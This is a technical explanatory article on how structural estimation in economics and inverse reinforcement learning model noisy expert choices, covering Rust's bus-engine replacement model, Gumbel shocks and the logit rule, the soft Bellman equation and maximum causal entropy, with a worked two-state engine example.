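# How noisy expert choices are modelled in structural estimation and inverse reinforcement learning

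## Why a model of perfect choice cannot explain real choices

Structural estimation and inverse reinforcement learning use the actions of a person, firm or system to infer what it wants. Economists developed structural estimation, and computer scientists independently developed inverse reinforcement learning somewhat later. In both, an analyst records the situations a decision maker faced and the actions it took, then looks for a reward function, a numerical payoff for each action in each situation, under which those actions make sense. Machine learning calls the decision maker the expert, although the expert can make mistakes. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find that they have converged on very similar mathematics.

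An expert who chooses perfectly almost always has a single best action in a given situation and takes it every time. Real experts' choices vary even in the same situation, so a model of perfect choice gives their data a probability of zero. The analyst therefore has to add a source of variation to the model, and which source they add affects the reward they estimate.

### What each field wants the reward for

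In economics, this work began with the statistical models of one-off choices that Daniel McFadden built in the 1970s. They describe a choice among a few alternatives, such as car, bus or train, where the analyst cannot see part of each alternative's payoff. In the 1980s John Rust extended them to repeated choices with future consequences, now called dynamic discrete choice. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Discrete Control Processes* (1985), Rust wanted to recover the objective that produced past behaviour, not just its statistical pattern, partly to test whether people optimise and partly to forecast. A pattern fitted to past behaviour forecasts poorly once a policy changes the payoffs, because the expert will then behave differently. His example was a bus company's maintenance manager deciding when to replace engines.

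Economists use such models to simulate policies that bear on decisions about education, labour market transitions, retirement and fertility, among others (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002, *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*). Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past data contain almost no evidence of what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022), in a study described by Rawat and Rust, estimated what car owners want under the high tax and then computed how they would buy and trade cars under other rates. In the model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol left most citizens better off, raised total revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Economists want to estimate the reward mainly so that they can make such predictions of behaviour under changed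 conditions, called counterfactuals.

Machine learning researchers reached the problem through reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. This works well when the reward is obvious, as in chess, where a win earns 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Nobody has an equally obvious formula for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how to extract a reward function from observed behaviour. They wanted both to model how humans and animals learn and to build agents that behave well in some domain. The second goal has dominated since. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the example of driving, where a good driver balances several aims but would struggle to write down how much weight each one gets. Researchers have since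 used a model with 360 million parameters to infer route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips.

The two purposes overlap more than this suggests. Using an agent outside the setting it was trained in is a kind of counterfactual. Rawat and Rust give the example of an autonomous car whose reward is learned from city driving. If the analyst has confused what drivers want with how city traffic moves, the car may do well in town and fail on country roads.

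### The decision problem

Both fields model the expert's problem as a Markov decision process. At each date the expert is in a state s and picks an action a from a finite list. The action yields an immediate reward r(s,a), which economists call flow utility, and moves the expert to a new state s′ with transition probability p(s′|s,a). The process is "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward t periods away is multiplied by β^t, where β is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

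A policy π(a|s) gives the probability that the expert takes action a in state s. The expert wants the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, and V(s) denotes that highest sum for an expert who starts in state s. Richard Bellman showed in the 1950s that V satisfies an equation comparing only today's actions:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) }

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The expression in braces is the hard action value Q(s,a), which is the payoff of an action now plus the discounted value of choosing perfectly ever after. It is called "hard" to distinguish it from a soft version, which allows for noisy choice later. Although V appears on both sides, the equation has exactly one solution. Putting any two guesses for V through the right-hand side shrinks the largest gap between them to at most β times its previous size, so repeating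 the step brings every starting guess closer to that solution.

### A worn engine

A problem with two states and two actions shows how this works. An engine is good or worn, and each period its owner keeps it or replaces it. Keeping costs 0 when the engine is good and 1 when it is worn. Replacing costs 2 in either state and guarantees a good engine next period. If kept, a good engine becomes worn with probability 0.5, and a worn one stays worn. The discount factor is 0.9. Rewards are costs with a minus sign, so every value below is negative.

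Suppose the best plan is to replace the engine only when it is worn. Then

V(good) = 0.9 × [0.5 V(good) + 0.5 V(worn)]

V(worn) = −2 + 0.9 V(good)

Substituting the second line into the first gives V(good) = −0.9/0.145 ≈ −6.21, so V(worn) ≈ −7.59. We can confirm that the plan is the best by computing all four action values and checking that no other action does better.

| State | Action | Reward now | Engine next period | Hard action value |
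|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Keep | 0 | Good or worn, 0.5 each | −6.21 |
| Good | Replace | −2 | Good | −7.59 |
| Worn | Keep | −1 | Worn | −7.83 |
| Worn | Replace | −2 | Good | −7.59 |

Keeping a good engine is worth 1.38 more than replacing it, while replacing a worn engine is worth only 0.24 more than keeping it. The 0.24 is what an owner loses by delaying the replacement for one period and choosing perfectly from then on. An owner who never replaced a worn engine would lose about 2.41, ten times as much. The decision also requires foresight, because replacing a worn engine is worthwhile only when three or more periods remain.

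### One deviation is enough

The solution gives the owner no reason to choose at random. An owner who tossed a coin over a worn engine would get the average of −7.83 and −7.59, which is worse than the −7.59 from choosing the better action. Randomising is harmless only when two actions tie for best, and almost any small change in a reward would break the tie. Economists therefore call the optimal policy "generically" deterministic.

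Suppose an analyst knows everything about the engine except the replacement cost, c, and has a log in which the owner met a worn engine 100 times, replaced it 99 times and kept it once. The standard method, maximum likelihood, computes the probability of the whole log for each candidate value of c and chooses the value that makes it highest. That probability is a product, with one factor π(a|s) for every choice and one factor p(s′|s,a) for every change of state. If c is below about 2.64, the model predicts that the owner replaces every worn engine, so the one he kept contributes a factor of zero. If c is above that, the model predicts that he keeps every worn engine, so each of the 99 replacements contributes a factor of zero. The product is zero in both cases, so the method cannot favour one candidate over another, even though the lower values fit 99 of the 100 choices.

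At c = 29/11 (about 2.64), the two actions tie for a worn engine, so any mixture of keeping and replacing is optimal. But the theory then doesn't predict whether the owner will keep one worn engine in a hundred or fifty in a hundred, which is what the analyst wants to explain. If the same log also shows that he once replaced a good engine and otherwise kept them, no value of c can account for his choices, because none produces a tie in both states.

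Christensen and Kiefer (2005), in *Investment in Advertising Campaigns and Search*, call this the curse of determinacy. Their example is a firm that faces high or low demand and decides each period whether to advertise. With their numbers, the firm should advertise only when demand is low. The likelihood has one part for changes in demand and another for the firm's choices, and the part for choices is either one or zero. They advise checking early whether any parameter value is consistent with the data. In many cases none will be, and the analyst will have to reject or modify the model before estimating it.

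An expert who never deviates from the optimal rule reveals little about the parameters behind it. If the engine's owner always keeps good engines and always replaces worn ones, the analyst learns only that c lies between 0 and 2.64, and more observations will not narrow the range. If she knows that c is 2 but not the owner's discount factor β, she learns only that β is at least two-thirds. Christensen and Kiefer find the same for the advertising firm, whose rule is optimal for every discount factor from about 0.714 upwards. Two states and two actions allow only four deterministic rules, so knowing which rule an expert follows cannot identify the exact value of a continuous parameter. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls this degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal, and treats it as a key issue. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch trace the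 observation to Russell in 1998.

The noise that makes the perfect-choice model fail may also show how close the options are in value. An owner might sometimes keep a worn engine but hardly ever replace a good one, as we would expect if keeping and replacing were close in value for the worn engine but not for the good one. To use this information, the analyst needs a rule that turns differences in value into frequencies of choice.

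### Putting the noise in

One repair still assumes that the expert chooses perfectly and attributes apparent deviations to errors in the records. Christensen and Kiefer show that if the analyst allows for a small, constant probability that the state or the action was misrecorded, a single observation that contradicts the model no longer drives the likelihood to zero. This is sensible where the data are poor, but it helps less where the records are sound and choices still vary. A constant rate of misrecorded actions also makes apparent deviations as common for good engines, where the loss from a real deviation would be 1.38, as for worn ones, where it would be 0.24.

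The alternative is to let the choice probabilities themselves lie strictly between 0 and 1. By far the most common way to do so is the logit rule, which machine learning calls softmax:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/σ)

Here the sum runs over all available actions b, and σ is the noise scale, or "temperature". The choice probabilities depend only on differences in Q. With two actions whose values differ by σ, the expert takes the better one about 73% of the time. As σ falls towards 0, the rule approaches perfect choice, and as σ grows, it approaches uniform random choice. Every action has positive probability, so no single choice can make the likelihood zero.

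Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It equals −Σ p log p, which is 0 when one action is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely (log 2, or about 0.69, for two actions).

Researchers have arrived at the logit rule, or something close to it, from at least four different explanations of where the noise comes from. The Q in the formula is not the same in all of them.

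- **Unobserved payoffs.** The expert chooses perfectly but responds to things the analyst cannot see, such as an odd noise from the engine or a mechanic who happens to be free, so that the choice looks random only from outside.
- **Maximum entropy.** The analyst, who knows only certain averages of the expert's behaviour, adopts the most spread-out policy that matches them, so as to assume no more than the data require.
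- **Costly information or control.** Finding out the true state, or steering precisely towards the best action, takes effort, and the expert stops short of perfection because the last bit of precision is not worth its price.
- **Mistakes.** The expert is trying to take the best action and sometimes fails, less often when the failure would cost more.

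## Choices driven by payoffs the observer cannot see

Economists use the term random utility for the idea that an expert who chooses perfectly looks random because the analyst cannot see part of his payoff. The payoff (or utility) is random only to the analyst, because the expert knows it when he chooses.

### From psychology to bus engines

Psychologists had the idea first. In 1927 Louis Thurstone proposed that a person comparing two objects, such as two tones for loudness, gives each one a fixed scale value plus a random disturbance and picks the one with the larger total. The same person can therefore answer differently on different trials. Thurstone gave the disturbances a normal distribution because the resulting scales agreed closely with the experimental data, but he thought other distributions were worth trying.

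In 1959 Duncan Luce modelled choice probabilities directly, without assuming anything about what goes on in the chooser's head. Under his Choice Axiom, every object i has a positive number v(i), and a person offered a set containing i picks it with probability v(i) divided by the sum of the v's in that set. The odds between two objects therefore do not depend on what else is on offer, a property called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Writing v as exp(Q/σ) turns Luce's rule into the logit rule.

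Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, traces how researchers found that these two theories are closely related. Luce tabulated their predictions for pairs of objects and found them almost identical. Eric Holman and Anthony Marley then showed that the match becomes exact, for sets of any size, if Thurstone's disturbances are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution (also called the type I extreme-value or double exponential distribution) instead of the normal. McFadden's models of one-off choices use the same mathematics, but their random term is the part of the payoff that the analyst cannot see.

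Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, built these hidden payoffs into his model of engine replacement. His expert was Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, who supplied monthly mileage records and the date of every engine replacement for 162 buses from 1974 to 1985. If only mileage mattered, the best policy would be to replace each engine once it passed a threshold mileage. But within one group of 37 buses of the same model and year, Zurcher replaced some engines at about 121,000 miles and others at 387,000, which no single threshold can explain.

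Analysts usually accounted for noisy choices by computing the optimal rule and adding a random error to its output. Rust objected that this is inconsistent, because the analyst derives the rule by assuming that the expert optimises, then fits it by assuming that he randomly fails to. To be consistent, the error term must be part of the problem the expert is solving, so it represents information that he has and the analyst lacks.

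In Zurcher's case, each option carried its own hidden payoff, or shock. A very bad shock to keeping an engine might be a component failure that sends the bus into the shop, and a very good one might be a driver's report that the bus is running smoothly. A bad shock to replacing the engine might be that every service bay is full or that no rebuilt engine is in stock, while a good one might be empty bays and spare engines. A maintenance manager would ordinarily know these things and would be right to let them change his decision.

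Zurcher's circumstances also suggest that he was acting on hidden information rather than making mistakes, since he had more than twenty years' experience of bus maintenance and a job to protect. Including hidden payoffs also lets the analyst estimate more parameters of the cost function. Rust could have recovered at most one from a strict threshold, which is a single number, whereas the shape of a replacement probability that rises gradually with mileage can identify several.

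A weakness of this interpretation is that Rust had no data on service bays, spare engines or drivers' reports. He suggested that the shocks could represent these factors but did not check whether they affected Zurcher's decisions. A referee pointed out that a full shop would delay work on several buses at once, whereas the model draws the shocks for each bus separately. Rust agreed but considered this minor compared with his other simplifications.

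### What Rust assumed about the shocks

Rust needed three assumptions to make the problem solvable. One of them, additivity, means that an expert who takes action a in state s receives r(s,a) + ε(a), with a separate shock ε(a) for every available action. He sees all the current shocks before choosing and picks the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a). Q(s,a), the soft action value, is the recorded payoff now plus the discounted value of the future, including what he will gain by seeing later shocks before he chooses. Additivity gives a dynamic choice the same form as Thurstone's comparison of two tones, with Q in place of the scale value. If the action has no effect on future states, the future adds the same amount to every option, and the model reduces to McFadden's model of a one-off choice.

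Conditional independence is the assumption that next period's shocks may depend on next period's recorded state but not on today's shocks, and that today's shocks affect the next recorded state only through the expert's action. In symbols, the joint probability of the next state s′ and the next shocks ε′ factors into g(ε′|s′) p(s′|s,a). Without this assumption, the expert's expectations would depend on today's shocks, and the analyst would have to compute a value for every combination of state and shocks, a much larger problem. With it, she needs only one value per recorded state and action, and the likelihood remains a product of choice probabilities and transition probabilities.

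Rust admitted that this was a strong assumption. A shortage of rebuilt engines can last for months, and a rattling part that nobody fixes will probably rattle again. He tested the assumption by adding the previous month's decision to the formula for the current one. If shocks don't carry over from month to month, the previous decision should have no effect once mileage is taken into account. He found no strong evidence against the assumption for the 37 buses from 1975 (a significance level of 0.15), but strong evidence against it for the newer buses (0.004). He suspected that the cause was lasting differences between individual buses, which would make their shocks look correlated over time.

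Under the extreme-value assumption, the shocks are independent across actions, and each follows a Gumbel distribution with the same scale σ. The analyst needs the probability that each action is best and the expected value of the best action, both of which require averaging over all possible shocks. Gumbel shocks give exact formulas for both, but Rawat and Rust note that approximating them with normal shocks, an equally natural choice, would take considerable computation.

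### Deriving the logit rule and the soft Bellman equation

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves these formulas in detail. A short version needs only the Gumbel's cumulative distribution. For a shock with mean zero it is

P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x/σ − γ))

where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. The standard deviation is about 1.28σ, and large positive shocks are more common than equally large negative ones.

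Let w(a) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ), let W be the sum of w(a) over all available actions, and let u = exp(−x/σ − γ). The total payoff from action a, Q(s,a) + ε(a), is at most x with probability exp(−w(a)u).

**The best total.** The largest total is no more than x only if every total is. Because the shocks are independent, the probabilities multiply:

P(largest total ≤ x) = product of exp(−w(a)u) over all a = exp(−Wu)

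This has the same form as the distribution for a single action, with W in place of w(a). The largest of several Gumbel totals is therefore itself a Gumbel, with the same scale and a higher mean. A normal distribution lacks this property. Since an action with weight w(a) has mean Q(s,a) = σ log w(a), the largest total has mean σ log W. This is what the expert can expect in state s before he sees the shocks:

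V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ)

Economists call the expert's expected payoff before the shocks are drawn the log-sum. It always exceeds the largest Q, because the expert chooses after seeing the shocks, but by no more than σ times the log of the number of actions.

**The logit rule.** Suppose action a wins with a total of exactly x. The probability density of its total at x is (w(a)u/σ) exp(−w(a)u), and the other totals all lie below x with probability exp(−(W − w(a))u). Multiplying the two gives (w(a)u/σ) exp(−Wu). The density of the largest total at x, whichever action supplies it, is (Wu/σ) exp(−Wu). Dividing the first by the second gives the probability that a is the winner:

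π(a|s) = w(a)/W = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/σ)

**The chosen action's shock.** The x has dropped out of that ratio, so the size of the winning total tells us nothing about which action won. It follows that the winning total averages V(s) for every action. An action with a low Q must have had a large shock to win, and the average shock of a chosen action makes up exactly the difference:

E[ε(a) | a chosen] = V(s) − Q(s,a) = −σ log π(a|s)

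When the expert takes an action that he chooses half the time, the average shock is 0.69σ, compared with 4.6σ for an action he chooses one time in a hundred. His average shock across all choices is σ times the entropy of those choices, which is why a model of hidden payoffs can have the same equations as one built on entropy.

**The soft Bellman equation.** Conditional independence lets the analyst use the log-sum as the value of next period's state, whatever today's shocks were. Substituting it into the definition of Q gives

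Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) σ log Σ exp(Q(s′,b)/σ)

where the outer sum runs over next states s′ and the inner one over next actions b. This is the ordinary Bellman equation with the log-sum in place of the maximum. Kang shows that changing every Q by at most some amount changes the log-sum by at most the same amount. The equation therefore has exactly one solution, which repeated substitution finds, just as in the model without shocks. As σ falls towards zero, that solution approaches the hard action values.

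The zero mean is a convention. If the analyst leaves γ out of the formula, the shocks average 0.577σ and every Q rises by the same constant, which does not change the choice probabilities.

### The engine with hidden payoffs

In the engine example, suppose that the owner faces mean-zero shocks with σ = 1. Their standard deviation of 1.28 is large beside the replacement cost of 2. The two unknown values now satisfy

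V(good) = log[exp(0.45 V(good) + 0.45 V(worn)) + exp(−2 + 0.9 V(good))]

V(worn) = log[exp(−1 + 0.9 V(worn)) + exp(−2 + 0.9 V(good))]

Repeated substitution leads to V(good) ≈ −2.57 and V(worn) ≈ −3.57, from which the rest follows.

| State | Action | Hard action value | Soft action value | Choice probability | Average shock when chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Keep | −6.21 | −2.76 | 0.825 | 0.19 |
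| Good | Replace | −7.59 | −4.31 | 0.175 | 1.74 |
| Worn | Keep | −7.83 | −4.21 | 0.525 | 0.64 |
| Worn | Replace | −7.59 | −4.31 | 0.475 | 0.75 |

The owner without shocks replaced every worn engine, but the owner with shocks keeps slightly more than half of them. Even before he sees the current shocks, his soft value for keeping is 0.10 higher than for replacing.

The preference has flipped because the shocks make a worn engine less of a burden. Replacing a worn engine costs 1 more this period than keeping it, but gives the owner a good engine next period. Without shocks, a good engine is worth 1.38 more than a worn one, or 1.24 after discounting by 0.9, which justifies the extra cost. With shocks, the gap is only 1.00, or 0.90 after discounting, which is less than the extra cost of replacement.

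The gap narrows because shocks add the most value when the options are nearly tied. With a worn engine, keeping and replacing have almost the same soft value, so the owner's choice depends mostly on the shocks. He replaces when a service bay is free and keeps when the engine happens to be running well, and being able to respond to the shocks in this way adds 0.64 to the value of his better option. With a good engine, keeping is so much better that the shocks seldom change his decision, and being able to respond to them adds only 0.19.

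The shocks also make the owner's recorded decisions look wasteful, even though every decision he makes is optimal in this model. His expected discounted costs, starting from a good engine, are 8.15, compared with 6.21 for the owner without shocks. But the shocks attached to the actions he picks are worth 5.58 to him, which brings his total payoff to −2.57. An analyst who took the recorded costs for the whole payoff would conclude that he manages his engine badly.

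### Fitting the model to data

The most direct way to fit the model is the nested fixed point method, which Rust devised for Zurcher's data. The analyst first guesses the unknown parameters, such as the replacement cost and the rate at which running costs rise with mileage. An inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation for that guess, and the logit rule converts the solution into choice probabilities. An outer loop computes the likelihood of the observed choices from those probabilities, adjusts the guess to raise it, and runs the inner loop again. The analyst can estimate the transition probabilities beforehand from the mileage records alone, because conditional independence separates them from the choices. Rust divided mileage into 90 intervals, and his IBM personal computer took about a minute to solve the equation once and about four minutes to evaluate the likelihood once on the full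 records. In the fast version of the inner loop, the computation in each step grows with the cube of the number of states, so the method becomes slow on large problems.

Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found in 1993 that the analyst can avoid solving the Bellman equation again for every guess, because the observed choice frequencies already reflect future values. Suppose the engine's owner replaces 17.5% of good engines and 47.5% of worn ones, and the analyst knows everything except the replacement cost c. For any action, V(s) = Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) when σ = 1. Replacing has the same Q in both states, since it costs c and leads to a good engine either way, so V(good) − V(worn) = log(0.475/0.175) ≈ 1.00. The odds of replacing a worn engine give Q(worn, replace) − Q(worn, keep) = log(0.475/0.525) ≈ −0.10. That difference must also equal 1 − c + 0.9 × 1.00, so the analyst recovers the true value,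 c ≈ 2.00, without solving a Bellman equation. In larger problems, she replaces the unknown average shock with −σ log of the observed frequency, which leaves a set of linear equations for V. Sharma, Kitani and Groeger brought the method to machine learning in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* (2017). They invert one matrix at the start and reuse it for every guess at the reward, and they report running up to five times as fast as a standard maximum-entropy method with no loss in the quality of the recovered reward. The method needs enough data to estimate the choice frequencies well, and Rawat and Rust note that errors in those frequencies make its reward estimates less precise than those of the nested fixed point. Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira later removed most of this disadvantage by recomputing the choice probabilities from the estimated reward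 and repeating the procedure.

### Is there a reason for the Gumbel shape?

The best theoretical argument for the Gumbel distribution comes from Yellott, who proved the converse of Holman and Marley's result that Gumbel disturbances produce Luce's rule. He showed that if the disturbances are independent and identically distributed, and if choices among three objects and among every pair of them obey Luce's axiom, the distribution must be Gumbel. He and McFadden had each proved weaker versions earlier, with extra conditions on the distribution.

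Yellott also derived the Gumbel from a condition weaker than Luce's axiom. Suppose someone can choose one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. If the same person could instead choose one drink from ten identical servings of each, it seems reasonable that the probability of choosing coffee should stay the same. In Thurstone's model each serving has its own disturbance, so each type of drink is now represented by the best of ten draws instead of a single draw. For the probabilities to stay the same for any number of copies and any scale values, taking the best of several draws must shift the distribution without changing its shape, and only the Gumbel has that property.

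But Yellott's uniqueness result requires at least three options, and Zurcher had only two, keeping an engine or replacing it. For two options, Yellott found other distributions that give exactly the same choice probabilities as the Gumbel, because those probabilities depend only on the difference between the two shocks, which must follow a logistic distribution. If the shocks have mean zero, the log-sum formula also still holds, because the expected value of the better option depends on the shocks only through that difference. Zurcher's choices therefore could not show that the individual shocks were Gumbel.

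The result also depends on the disturbances being independent. Adding the same random amount to every option leaves all choices unchanged, so Yellott thought it was impossible to recover the distribution of the disturbances from choices without independence. He later disproved his own conjecture that three objects would be enough to distinguish any two distributions. His counterexample does not apply to the Gumbel, which his earlier proof covers.

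The independence assumption is questionable even in the drinks example. Suppose coffee, tea and milk are equally attractive, so each has a probability of one third. Adding a second cup of coffee raises the modelled probability of choosing coffee to one half, because each cup gets an independent disturbance. But a person who doesn't feel like coffee today will feel the same about both cups. Offering ten of everything hides this problem, because every drink gains equally from the extra draws.

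Researchers who use the Gumbel distribution mostly give a more practical reason. Sharma and colleagues call it "numerically convenient". Rawat and Rust describe the extreme-value assumption as restrictive but justify it by the computation it saves, and they give the same reason for the independence assumption. Neither group defends the Gumbel by claiming that the payoffs hidden from the analyst really have this shape. The choice of shape matters least when there are two options. Yellott reports that Luce's rule, Thurstone's normal model and a third, quite different model fit a large body of data on paired choices about equally well, so an analyst of such data loses little by picking the model that is easiest to compute.

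## Maximum entropy as the least committed prediction

An analyst who uses the hidden-payoff model has to assume a distribution for what she cannot observe, and analysts usually justify the Gumbel distribution by its convenience. The maximum-entropy approach derives the same logit rule without any claim about the expert's thinking.

In 1957, the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed the general principle that when many probability distributions fit the known facts, we should use the one with the highest entropy. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, call this the "least committed" distribution. Suppose we know only that a loaded die averages 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5. Under the principle, each number is about 1.45 times as likely as the number before it. Other distributions also average 4.5, including some in which a three never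 comes up, but the average gives us no reason to rule out threes.

### Matching the expert's averages

In inverse reinforcement learning, the known facts are usually averages of features, measurable quantities such as a car's speed or the number of engines replaced. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(s,a) = θ·f(s,a), with unknown weights θ. The expert's expected total reward is then the same weighted sum of his average feature totals, so an agent that matches those totals earns as much as the expert on average, whatever the weights are.

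But the averages rarely determine the behaviour. As Ziebart and colleagues point out, usually no optimal policy reproduces them, while many random policies do. The engine example shows how different those policies can be. Suppose the analyst knows the costs of keeping and replacing the engine, and that the owner's discounted costs average 8.15 when starting from a good engine. All three policies below produce that average. The last column gives the causal entropy, the discounted sum of the entropies of the owner's choices.

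| Good engines replaced | Worn engines replaced | Average discounted cost | Causal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.7% | 8.15 | 0.33 |
| 19.2% | 100% | 8.15 | 3.58 |
| 17.5% | 47.5% | 8.15 | 5.58 |

Predicting the first policy means claiming that the owner never replaces a good engine, and predicting the second means claiming that he never keeps a worn one. The average cost supports neither claim. The third policy has the highest causal entropy of all policies that cost 8.15, and it is the same policy that the owner with Gumbel shocks follows. In that model, 5.58 was the value of the shocks to the owner. Here it measures the analyst's uncertainty about what the owner will do.

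Entropy matters less when the analyst has more features. If she records total replacements and total periods with a worn engine as separate features, their two averages determine both choice probabilities, so only one policy matches them.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated helicopter. They generated five training flights by adding noise to the actions of a controller that was optimal for hovering. A rival method, which searches for a cost function that makes the demonstrated flights optimal, performed poorly because no optimal flight had the same features as the demonstrations. The maximum-entropy model matched the demonstrations' average cost by construction. The optimal controller for its learned cost function did at least as well as the demonstrations and often better, though the guarantee behind this requires quadratic costs.

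### Entropy as inference and entropy as a goal

Entropy can also be part of the agent's own objective. In entropy-regularised control, the agent maximises the expected discounted sum of r(s,a) + σH(π(s)), where H(π(s)) is the entropy of its choice probabilities in state s. Rawat and Rust describe a well-known case, the soft Q-learning of Haarnoja and colleagues (2017). Ordinary Q-learning estimates action values by trial and error, and it is certain to find the right values only if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. An agent that always takes the action that currently looks best will not do this, so soft Q-learning rewards entropy to keep the agent exploring. The engineer writes this objective and picks σ, so the entropy term is a design choice rather than a hypothesis about the agent's preferences.

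Jaynes's principle is a rule for the observer and does not require the expert to value entropy. The literature does not always distinguish this rule from a claim about the expert's preferences. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduce the method as a model of someone who maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, and then derive it as an inference problem. Both approaches lead to the same mathematics but require the analyst to assume different things about the expert.

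### Deriving the logit rule again

Let F be the discounted total of each feature, Σ β^t f(s_t,a_t). The analyst chooses the policy that solves

maximise H(π) = E[−Σ β^t log π(a_t|s_t)]

subject to (average F under π) = (average F for the expert)

The method is called "causal" because each choice probability may depend only on what the expert could have known at the time. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains that the term rules out information from later in the trajectory. Without this restriction, the analyst might use the fact that an engine wore out on Friday to predict whether the owner replaced it on Thursday. *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2013) describes the task as estimating an unknown process from its interactions with a known one. In the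 engine example, the owner's choices are the unknown process and wear is the known one.

The standard way to solve a constrained problem is to give each constraint a price, called a Lagrange multiplier. With one multiplier θ per feature, the analyst maximises

H(π) + θ·(average F under π − average F for the expert)

For any fixed θ the expert's average is a constant, so she only has to maximise the expected value of

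Σ β^t [θ·f(s_t,a_t) − log π(a_t|s_t)]

This is the objective of an agent with reward θ·f and an entropy bonus, where the multipliers θ are the reward weights. She never assumed that the expert was such an agent.

To solve it, she can start from the last date and work backwards. Kang proves the step for a single date, where she has a number x(a) for each action and must choose probabilities p(a) to maximise Σ p(a)[x(a) − log p(a)]. Setting the derivative to zero gives

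x(a) − log p(a) − 1 − η = 0

where η is the multiplier that makes the probabilities add up to one. So p(a) is proportional to exp(x(a)), which is the logit rule. The bracket x(a) − log p(a) then has the same value for every action, log Σ exp(x(b)), and that is also the maximum.

On the last date x(a) is just θ·f(s,a). On earlier dates it also includes the discounted value of what follows:

Q(s,a) = θ·f(s,a) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

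V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s,b))

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

When there is no last date, the same equations hold with one Q and one V for all dates. They are the soft Bellman equation and logit rule of the hidden-payoff model, with σ = 1. There is no separate noise scale because the size of the weights determines how noisy the choices are, with larger weights producing more precise choices. An expert with reward r and noise scale σ will therefore appear to have the reward r/σ.

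Gleave and Toyer warn that the optimization problem is not convex in the separate choice probabilities, so a policy at which the derivative is zero may not be the best one. Ziebart and colleagues make the problem convex by solving instead for the probability of a whole sequence of actions, given the states revealed along the way. Their derivation requires that some policy can achieve the averages and that every action has positive probability. An owner who replaces every worn engine and no good ones breaks the second requirement, and the weights would have to grow without limit to match him. Letting the averages differ slightly solves this.

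### Finding the weights

The remaining task is to find the θ for which the model's averages equal the expert's. For a given θ, the maximum of the priced objective is

g(θ) = V(s₀) − θ·(average F for the expert)

where s₀ is the starting state. The right θ makes g as small as possible, and the slope of g is the model's average features minus the expert's. So the analyst raises the weight on any feature that the expert has more of than the model does, lowers the weight on any that he has less of, and solves the soft Bellman equation again after each change.

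In the engine example with total cost as the only feature, she might start with no penalty on cost. The model owner then decides whether to replace each engine by tossing a coin, and his costs average 11.45, which is too high. A penalty of 2 per unit of cost lowers the average to 7.09, which is too low, and a penalty of 1 gives 8.15, which matches the observed average. If she uses the two separate features instead, matching them gives weights of −2 per replacement and −1 per period of running a worn engine. These weights correspond to the owner's actual costs when σ = 1.

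She would get the same answer from maximum likelihood. The log probability of a choice is Q(s,a) − V(s), and Q contains the expected value of the next state. When she adds these terms along the expert's path and averages, each expected next value cancels the V subtracted one date later. What remains, apart from terms that do not involve θ, is

θ·(average F for the expert) − V(s₀)

This is −g(θ), so the weights that maximise the likelihood also minimise g. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) uses this to show that maximum causal entropy and Rust's nested fixed point, a method from economics, follow the same gradient and are equivalent when the reward is a weighted sum of features.

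In practice the match is inexact for two reasons. The cancellation requires the engine's recorded wear to follow the model's transition probabilities exactly, which Gleave and Toyer consider a reasonable approximation only for large datasets. With discounting, the matching likelihood also weights a choice at date t by β^t, whereas Rust's likelihood weights every choice equally. The two can therefore give somewhat different estimates from the same finite log.

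### A guarantee against the worst case

Ziebart and colleagues give a formal justification for the intuition that the analyst should make the least committed prediction. They prove that the maximum causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case log-loss over all the ways the expert could be behaving that are consistent with his feature averages. Log-loss is a penalty equal to minus the log of the probability that a forecaster gave to the action that occurred.

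In the engine example, an analyst who forecasts with the third policy in the table has an expected discounted loss of V(s₀) plus the owner's average cost, or −2.57 + 8.15 = 5.58. The owner's average cost is the same under all three policies, so she loses 5.58 whichever one he follows. If he follows the third, any other forecast has a higher expected loss, because the best forecast of a random choice is its true probabilities. Every other forecast therefore has a worst case above 5.58. If she forecast with the second policy, her loss would be infinite the first time the owner kept a worn engine.

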